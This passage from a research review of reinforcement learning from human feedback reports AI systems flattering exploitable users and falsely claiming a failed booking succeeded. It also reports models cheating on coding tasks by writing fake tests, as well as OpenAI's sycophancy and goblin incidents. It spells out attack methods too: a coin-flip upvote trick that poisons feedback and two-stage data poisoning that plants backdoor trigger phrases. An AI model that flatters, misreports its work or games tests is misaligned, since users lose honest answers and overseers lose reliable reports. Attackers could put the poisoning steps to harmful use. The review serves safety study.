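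With these numbers, flattery increases expected reward when a user is more likely than not to be exploitable. Only one user in 50 is exploitable, so a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. The simulated users came with written character descriptions, which made strong cues easy to find. A single message from a real user would probably reveal less, though a long conversation or a stored memory of earlier ones could reveal a lot.

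Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards and were surprised by how little they helped. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training data. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. This could easily mislead a developer who relies on those benchmarks.

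The second safeguard was a judge model that removed conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In a booking task, the chatbot used a tool that failed without the user seeing it. Training on user ratings taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up bad weather at the destination. In the therapy setting, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

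Standard tests did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

No real people took part, and some of the simulated feedback was deliberately unrealistic. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which ordinary RLHF made models better at misleading human raters about factual and coding questions. The user study supports the general mechanism, though its models could not single out individuals.

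*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides later supporting evidence from a production chatbot. The chatbot's team trained models to predict thumbs up and whether a user would continue the conversation. Both predictions agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model when comparing chatbot versions, but both failed as direct training rewards. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured wordy answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. The team knew of the same problem from ChatGPT. Ratings also varied with the kind of task, so the predictor could score well by recognising romantic role-play instead of judging quality. The team now uses these predictions only as extra scores for ranking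 candidate answers. This does not show a deployed chatbot picking out vulnerable users, but the feedback clearly contained the biases it would need to do so.

### Votes cast in bad faith

Exploitable users give sincere feedback, while malicious users deliberately vote for wrong answers. Companies had some reason to think malicious feedback was a minor risk, since users can rate answers but cannot write them.

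Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around that limit in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and reply with a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then gives a thumbs up whenever the false one appears. The coin is needed because the attacker can only upvote a falsehood that the chatbot produces, but upvotes do little to reinforce one that it already produces every time. The attacker also includes a normal question on the subject, so that the falsehood carries over to people who ask that question without mentioning a coin.

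To find out how much damage votes could do in principle, Hillel and colleagues first put false answers directly into the training data, which ordinary users cannot do. They poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples, some of them about an invented animal called a wag. The trained 7-billion-parameter model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

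The coin-flip attack needs no special access, and it also changed the model's output for all users. A few hundred interactions could make the model produce invented facts, false financial news or insecure code. The attack worked with two training methods. The main weakness of the evidence is that one attacker supplied a tenth of all the training examples, far more than a single user of a large service normally could.

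### Raters who disagree with themselves

Removing unreliable raters seems an obvious precaution, and one way to find them is to check whether they rate the same thing the same way twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two public datasets of human ratings. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers help. Another gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

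These are extreme cases, but milder ones are common. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When a rater scored two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points 36% of the time. Some of these differences were justified because the prompts really did differ in harmfulness. But when the two prompts meant the same thing, the scores were still more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

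Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If their inconsistency were random, removing them would have made the averages steadier without moving them much. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so filtering by consistency makes the data stricter, even if no one intends it to.

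It is unclear whether the stricter verdicts are better. Somebody who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent without judging carefully, and somebody with an odd idea of "harmful" can apply it consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so companies cannot solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person. Working conditions might matter more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that shared stress could push many raters' choices in the same direction, but they have not yet tested the idea.

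### Learning from comparisons when some are corrupt

Another approach keeps all the raters and limits the influence of any small set of comparisons. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an adversary can corrupt up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, altering both the votes and the recorded answers, although it calls this Huber contamination. It models the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, such as an answer's length or politeness.

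1. A filter removes comparisons whose features look abnormal.
2. The method estimates the weights, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit them worst and estimates the weights again from the rest. It repeats this until the fit stops improving.
3. When the data cover every feature well, it hands the resulting reward to an offline reinforcement learning method that can itself tolerate corruption. Otherwise, it keeps every set of weights that fits the data almost as well and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

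How much damage remains depends on coverage. If only a few comparisons involve answers that differ in politeness, corrupting those few is enough to control the weight on politeness. The three guarantees, for plenty of data and a small ε, are:

| What the compared answers must cover | How the largest possible regret grows | Reduction in ε needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in every combination of features (*uniform coverage*) | Almost in proportion to ε | About 2-fold |
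| The differences that matter for a good policy (*low relative condition number*) | ε^(1/4) | 16-fold |
| The same, with a further limit on how thinly the data cover the good policy's average features (*generalized coverage ratio*) | √ε | 4-fold |

The first condition gives the best guarantee but is rarely realistic, because it requires comparisons that vary in every direction, including directions no sensible policy would explore. The guarantees also weaken as the number of features and steps grows. A language model represents an answer with thousands of features, so the guarantees are probably too loose to be useful for language models. The only experiments were small simulations, and the method requires knowing ε in advance.

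The second step discards whatever the majority's weights explain worst, which can include feedback from an honest minority with unusual needs, like the students who want to hear about the Pell Grant. Better mathematics would not remove this difficulty, because such a minority can look the same as an attack. Setting ε high enough to stop attackers may discard that minority's feedback too.

### Can a method make honesty pay?

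Unlike an attacker in the previous model, who may do anything, a self-interested rater lies only if lying leads to a policy they prefer. A well-designed method might therefore remove the reason to lie. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. In one example, action A scores ½ on each of two features, and action B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, and rater 2 cares only about the second. If both are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to ¾. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total falls to ½ and B wins.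 Rater 1's real reward rises from ½ to ¾, while rater 2's falls from ½ to 0. The paper also proves that, for one published method, a single strategic rater among many can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad.

Insisting on honesty can also provably lead to a large loss in reward. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and k raters, any strategyproof method has a worst case in which the average reward is at least (k − 1)/k below the best possible. With ten raters, the shortfall is at least 0.9.

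The proof turns the training method into a voting rule, with the policy's possible actions as the candidates. If the method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections, then leaves only two possibilities.

- The rule always follows one particular rater. Suppose this dictator values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, which gives an average reward of 1/k, when B would have given almost 1.
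- The rule only ever chooses between two fixed actions. Those two may be worthless to everyone while a third would please them all.

This is a worst case over all possible preferences, and real raters usually agree on many things. Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the available policies can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median of each weight across raters, so one person with extreme weights can shift the result only slightly. It then allows for estimation error by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

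The method is only approximately strategyproof. A rater can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. This bound requires each rater's comparisons to cover all the policies a lie might produce, not just the good ones. With k honest raters, the regret is at most of order √(d/k) + k·√(d/n). More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, so doubling the number of raters while keeping the second term constant takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. The guarantee also relies on the median weight being close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, the median rater is mildly against mentioning the grant, so a median would make the same mistake as Borda count.

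### One reward model or many?

Much of the trouble with pooling feedback comes from discarding the record of who gave it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) keeps that information by inferring a hidden variable for each user from their choices and giving it to both the reward model and the policy. The policy can then adapt its behavior to each user's preferences.

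Knowing the raters can also help a builder who still wants a single policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues show that two anonymous comparisons from the same person are enough to estimate how much raters differ and partly correct the ranking. They conclude that to reach the policy with the highest average reward while using data efficiently, builders have to train separate reward models for different types of rater and average them, which takes more compute and storage.

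New users are a further problem because the reward model has seen few or none of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that adapts to a person from a few of their comparisons, without retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer network mispredicts some people's preferences however many comparisons it is given. Adding the time each choice took removes this error in their analysis, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting a different kind of extra information by asking raters to compare three answers at a time.

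Personalisation can contain malicious users, but it removes a protection for exploitable ones. A malicious user's vote for a false claim about wags would mostly affect that user's own reward model, not everyone's. In the flattery example, a pooled policy that cannot identify users learns to be frank, because the other 98% outvote the people who reward flattery. A reward model fitted to one exploitable user predicts 90% approval for flattery and 40% for frankness, so a policy trained on it can learn to flatter that user without first identifying who is exploitable. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of targeting to a hidden trigger that users can plant in a model by accident, and expect models tailored to individual users to make the problem worse.

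One sensible approach is to personalise matters of taste, such as length and tone, but keep one shared standard for truth and safety. Shirali and colleagues likewise prefer a single policy where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a warm tone can become flattery. The shared standard also needs its own raters, and their judgements still have to be pooled.

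## How does an error in one training stage reach a released model?

Developers train a chatbot in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. *Supervised fine-tuning* on example answers, written by people or other models, usually comes before reinforcement learning. An error can pass between stages in the model itself, or through answers the model writes that developers reuse as training data. In the best-documented case, which was mostly harmless, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often because of a reward meant for one optional personality.

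### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

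The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could pick a personality for ChatGPT, which changed its *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The "Nerdy" instructions were to act as a playful, wise mentor. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

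OpenAI then compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the bonus was.

Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Someone tracking only Nerdy's share of the mentions would have missed this spread, because the share stays at two thirds if mentions triple in both cases.

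The habit also entered later training data. OpenAI describes a loop of five steps, and its fixes acted on different parts of it:

| Step | Fix |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins |
| 2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word | The same change ended the bonus for these answers |
| 3. The model uses the word more often in its training answers | No separate fix |
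| 4. Some of these answers become data for supervised fine-tuning | OpenAI filtered out training data with creature words |
| 5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word | In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, an instruction told GPT-5.5 to avoid creatures |

OpenAI also retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often, because users could no longer select the prompt that triggered most of the mentions. Removing the prompt did not change what the model had learned.

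The training fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its supervised data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but the habit still increased again from GPT-5.4. The instruction in Codex only suppressed the habit, and users could remove the instruction. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

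OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its post does not report the most direct test, a training run without the Nerdy reward. Some other change that made all answers more playful could also have raised mentions by the same proportion with and without the prompt.

### Why a habit can outlast its reward

A simple model shows why it helps to fix both the reward and the data. Let x be the share of a model's answers that contain the word after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning multiplies this share by g. A fraction m of the next model's supervised data comes from the resulting answers, and the rest is human text, in which a share h contains the word. If the next model reproduces the frequencies in its data, it starts with

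x_next = m·g·x + (1 − m)·h

While the word is rare, the habit keeps growing if m·g is above 1. Suppose half the data come from the previous model (m = 0.5), the reward triples the word's frequency (g = 3), and 0.1% of human examples contain the word. The share of examples containing it then rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.35%, and 0.58% over three rounds of training.

If the builders now remove the reward (g = 1), the next model still starts at 0.34%. The excess over the human rate only halves with each new model. A perfect filter on the model-written half would bring the share down to 0.05% at once, but the builders would have to know which words to filter.

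Researchers have studied more general versions of this loop, such as *model collapse*, in which repeated training on earlier models' output moves a model further and further from the original data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) notes that the outcome seems to depend on how the builders generate the new data and how much human data they keep, which corresponds to 1 − m here. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites evidence that retraining on a model's own output, combined with user feedback from deployment, can systematically amplify a bias in preferences.

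### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

After OpenAI's report, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the models on answers that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each run. One was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

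With the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Training under a more distinctive persona mostly kept the habit there, unless an earlier stage had already taught it without a system prompt:

| Training | Goblin mentions under the persona prompt | Goblin mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
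| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The persona stage barely affected responses to other prompts when it was the only training. When it followed the earlier stage, it raised mentions in those responses by about 22 percentage points. Testing the persona stage on a fresh model would therefore have been misleading.

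Teaching one habit in the first stage can also make a different habit, taught later, spread more widely to other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues taught goblins first and flattery second, the difference in flattery between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

They propose that a model has a default persona that affects its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that produces activations similar to the default's changes this persona, while training under a prompt that produces very different activations mostly changes a local persona. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, the further a prompt's activations were from the default, the less the habit spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This could explain how Nerdy training affected the rest of ChatGPT. However, the experiment does not reproduce the original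 case, because it taught the goblin habit through examples and OpenAI's training used a reward.

As a possible safeguard, the researchers added a KL penalty that applied only to answers without a system prompt. For Qwen trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, with no loss under the training prompt.

They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the model could pass by writing its own fake test. Ordinary GRPO led to cheating in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With the new penalty, cheating stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% before training. A standard KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. The accuracy of each method varied by several points between runs,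 so the accuracy ranking is less certain than the drop in cheating.

### Changes that looked good separately

A more serious error reached users a year before the goblin report. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

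OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

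Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A test that only checks which answer scores higher would approve each change separately, while a test that measures the margin would show it shrinking from the first change.

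OpenAI's results on tests with fixed questions looked good, but none of those tests that it required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, and people seemed to like it. These tests were a weak check on the new reward because both counted thumbs up and thumbs down, so a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery could do well on both. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

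Outside reporting broadly supports this account but differs on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily, and the reporters write that OpenAI gave such metrics more weight than the team's concerns.

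Withdrawing the update did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised to change its reviews by testing for sycophancy before launches, treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to have volunteers try models before launch.

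An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It said OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among default personalities. The goblin habit later came from training for the personality feature.

### Deliberate errors in two stages

Both of these errors were accidental. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of deliberately corrupting more than one training stage in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The simulated attacker wanted a *backdoor*, a secret phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

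The researchers trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 first on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and then on human preference data. In different runs, they altered some of the refusals, some of the preference pairs, or both. They measured how often the final model complied with harmful test questions that contained a specific phrase.

Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, produced compliance above 90% after supervised fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced it to almost zero. One of their preference methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. With DPO, the smallest Qwen model gave these results:

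| Altered refusals | Altered preference pairs | Compliance when the phrase is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Corrupting both stages helped the attacker, but corrupting the preference data alone was already dangerous. The percentages refer to different datasets, so splitting 1.5% between them does not keep the number of altered records constant.

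The stages interacted more strongly when the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO. Altering either 5% of the preference pairs or the refusals had almost no effect on its own. Altering both created a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

Sanderson and colleagues call this the *single-attacker illusion*, because an attack on either stage looks negligible when tested alone. The strong results required the same secret phrase in both stages, so they don't show that independent attackers can add up to a serious threat, although the name suggests it. In a test on Llama with a different phrase for each stage, the attacks did not reinforce each other. When a prompt contained both phrases, the later stage's attack dominated.

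They also argue that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, but their three-stage test suggests that it can do more. Clean DPO between supervised fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and a corrupted reward model could not bring it back. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

An earlier study of such attacks, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), suggests taking the data for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model. Keeping the sources separate may be hard when models write much of the data, because two datasets from different suppliers can contain answers from the same model, along with its habits.

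### Testing the stages together

Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. Training one model with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out one takes only 11 runs. In the flattery example, this would find the problem, because leaving out any of the three changes makes the frank answer win again. The method can miss a cause when either of two changes is enough to produce the error on its own.

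Tests also need to cover prompts to which a reward did not apply. To find verbal tics, builders could compare how often each word appears in the outputs of successive models. Nobody would have to suspect a particular word, such as "goblin", in advance, but someone would still have to decide which increases matter.

OpenAI's two cases cannot show how often errors pass between stages or how many ordinary testing catches. Both became public after users noticed something odd, so they are probably easier to spot than most errors. Outsiders also cannot rerun the training to check the explanations. A backdoor would be even harder to find, because neither leaving out changes nor counting words would reveal it unless the test prompts contained the secret phrase.

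## Does training on high-regret situations correct the bias or amplify it?

Testing can reveal a hidden fault, and training can correct it, only if they include a situation that triggers it. Regret-based training searches for such situations by choosing levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best possible return. This can correct a bias that ordinary training leaves in place, as long as the reward in those levels is correct. If the reward is wrong, the search should amplify the error, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

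### How a mouse learns the wrong goal

Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in nearly all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn almost the same reward. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run there just as skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, in this case the *proxy goal* of reaching the corner. It can happen even when every training record is correct, if too few training mazes put the cheese outside the corner.

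*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, defines two kinds of level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *proxy-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a set amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are proxy-distinguishing. Proxy-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels.

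### What each objective permits

Real training never finds the exact best policy, so the theorems allow a tolerance ε for imperfect optimisation. This ε is different from the contamination rate, which uses the same letter. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem about ordinary training concerns policies that come within ε of the best average return on the training levels. If α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true return there. The proof constructs it:

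1. Take a policy that is best for the proxy goal in every level and, in distinguishing levels, loses more than C of the true return.
2. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses nothing.
3. In distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1. They make up a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

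By the minimax regret theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture. If the teacher finds only nearly the worst levels, the difference in regret adds to the bound.

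Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing (α = 0.01), every maze in deployment is distinguishing, and the tolerance is 0.02. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner loses 0.9 of the return in each distinguishing maze. Its average loss in training is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is within the tolerance, but its average loss in deployment is 0.9. Minimax regret with the same tolerance limits the loss in deployment to 0.02. Maximising average return guarantees that limit only if the tolerance is a hundred times stricter, at 0.0002, because an average loss of ε in training allows a loss of up to ε/α in the distinguishing mazes.

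The theorem about average return shows that a network can learn the wrong goal, but not that this is likely. The goal it learns also depends on what it picks up most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then let them choose between pairs of objects. The agents usually preferred objects with the goal's shape to objects with its colour. Agents then trained on a different goal kept preferences from the earlier stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have. A mouse that already values the corner might therefore learn little about cheese from more mazes where the cheese is in the corner.

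### How rare can the corrective levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three maze environments. Their ordinary method was *domain randomisation*, which trains on new levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran 0% and 100%. They compared the methods mainly by the trained policies' returns in new levels, most of which were distinguishing.

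| Environment | Usual training maze | Proxy goal | Distinguishing share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect keys, even unneeded ones | About 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary mazes and pursued the proxy goal in the others, so they had not simply failed to learn.

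The regret-based methods were *prioritised level replay* and ACCEL. Prioritised level replay stores the randomly generated levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also adds edited copies of stored levels. The researchers paired each method with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracted the policy's current average return in a level from the highest return it had ever achieved there. The other used the exact best possible return, which can feasibly be calculated only in small mazes like these.

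When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training mixture, all four combinations succeeded in Cheese in the Corner. ACCEL with the exact calculation learned the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. Prioritised level replay with the practical estimate was the least robust overall, and failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. A teacher cannot store a level it has never generated, so when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the only method that succeeded was a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

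The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing mazes had 10 keys but only 3 chests. The mouse rarely achieved a high return in them by chance, so the highest recorded return was too low, which made the estimated regret too low as well. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to fill its store with edited levels made the bias worse.

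Training for longer with domain randomisation was less effective than selecting high-regret levels. In Cheese on a Dish, policies trained with domain randomisation gradually learned the right goal at a share of 0.1%, but only after more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than policies trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret worked much worse. In Cheese in the Corner, it meant that for most training mixtures about 80% of the stored levels were impossible to solve, and the policies failed even in ordinary mazes.

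The exact percentages may not carry over to other environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input to make the dish prominent. When they encoded it only once, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even at small shares.

### When the reward in the rare levels is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. Contamination can also cluster in rare cases, as it did among the hospital's patients over 75. The effect of such clustering on regret-based training is deduced here from the definition of regret, not from experiments.

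Suppose a faulty scorer gives 1 for reaching the corner and 0 for reaching the cheese in the 1% of mazes where the two differ. Ignoring path lengths, the regrets are:

| | Mouse that seeks the cheese | Mouse that seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded regret when the cheese is in the corner | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded regret when the cheese is elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| True regret when the cheese is elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
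| Average recorded loss in training | 0.01 | 0 |

A mouse with the right goal, seeking the cheese, appears to have the largest possible regret in exactly the mazes with the wrong reward. The teacher therefore concentrates on these mazes, which train the mouse to go to the corner. The minimax theorem still holds, but for the recorded reward, so with a tolerance of 2% it guarantees that the mouse goes to the corner in at least 98% of runs in these mazes. Ordinary training with the same tolerance still allows the right goal, because seeking the cheese lowers the average recorded reward by only 0.01.

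Even a small share of wrong rewards could do a lot of damage under minimax regret. Suppose the scorer assigns the wrong reward in 10% of the distinguishing mazes, and the mouse cannot tell which. Maximising average return favours the cheese, because the other 90% reward it. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability p, its recorded regret is 1 − p in the correctly rewarded mazes and p in the others. Minimax regret minimises the larger of the two, which happens at p = ½, so the mouse ignores the cheese half the time. The result would be the same if only one distinguishing maze in a thousand had the wrong reward, because minimax regret does not depend on how common a level is.

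A related experiment in supervised learning supports part of this argument. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (2021) tested methods for speeding up training by concentrating on the examples with the highest loss. On deliberately corrupted datasets, two of the methods oversampled the corrupted examples and made training worse. The size of the effect may differ when training prioritizes regret instead of loss and the model chooses actions in an environment.

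Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with random noise. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) points out that a noisy experience can keep a high prediction error, and so a high priority, however often the policy trains on it. It proposes prioritising experiences by how much their error can still fall. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) instead uses an estimate of the average error, which removes random effects. Neither remedy should help against a reward that is wrong in the same way every time, because the policy can learn to predict and obtain it.

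The same risk could arise with language models. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) describes a method that selects prompts with high estimated regret and generates variations of them. The method estimates regret from rewards, so if a reward model overrates a bad answer to a prompt, the method could generate many more prompts like it.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, describes nearly the opposite approach. The developers sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed the problem if most of them gave the same answer and the answer key disagreed, because the key was probably wrong. This protects against contaminated keys, but it would also remove problems with correct keys that the model consistently gets wrong. In the mouse example, it would remove the mazes that train the mouse to leave the corner.

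High apparent regret does not show whether the policy or the reward is at fault. Trusted people could check the reward in the levels the teacher selects most often. This should take much less work than checking a random sample large enough to contain the same levels.

### Estimating regret without the best policy

The best policy for a level is usually unknown, so PAIRED, an early method, trained a second policy and estimated regret as the difference between the two policies' returns. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says this takes a lot of computation.

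*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced two estimates of regret that take less compute. Both use the policy's *value function*, a learned prediction of its future return. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which results exceed the prediction. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the policy has achieved in a level.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws in both regret approximations. Positive value loss is high when a policy does better than expected, but in a difficult level the policy usually does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good run, which is unlikely in the hardest levels. In practice, both favour levels that the policy already solves often. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in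 Open-Ended Worlds*, the experiments in *No Regrets* (2024) found that both also correlate poorly with *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in the level. Learnability is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero when the policy always or never succeeds.

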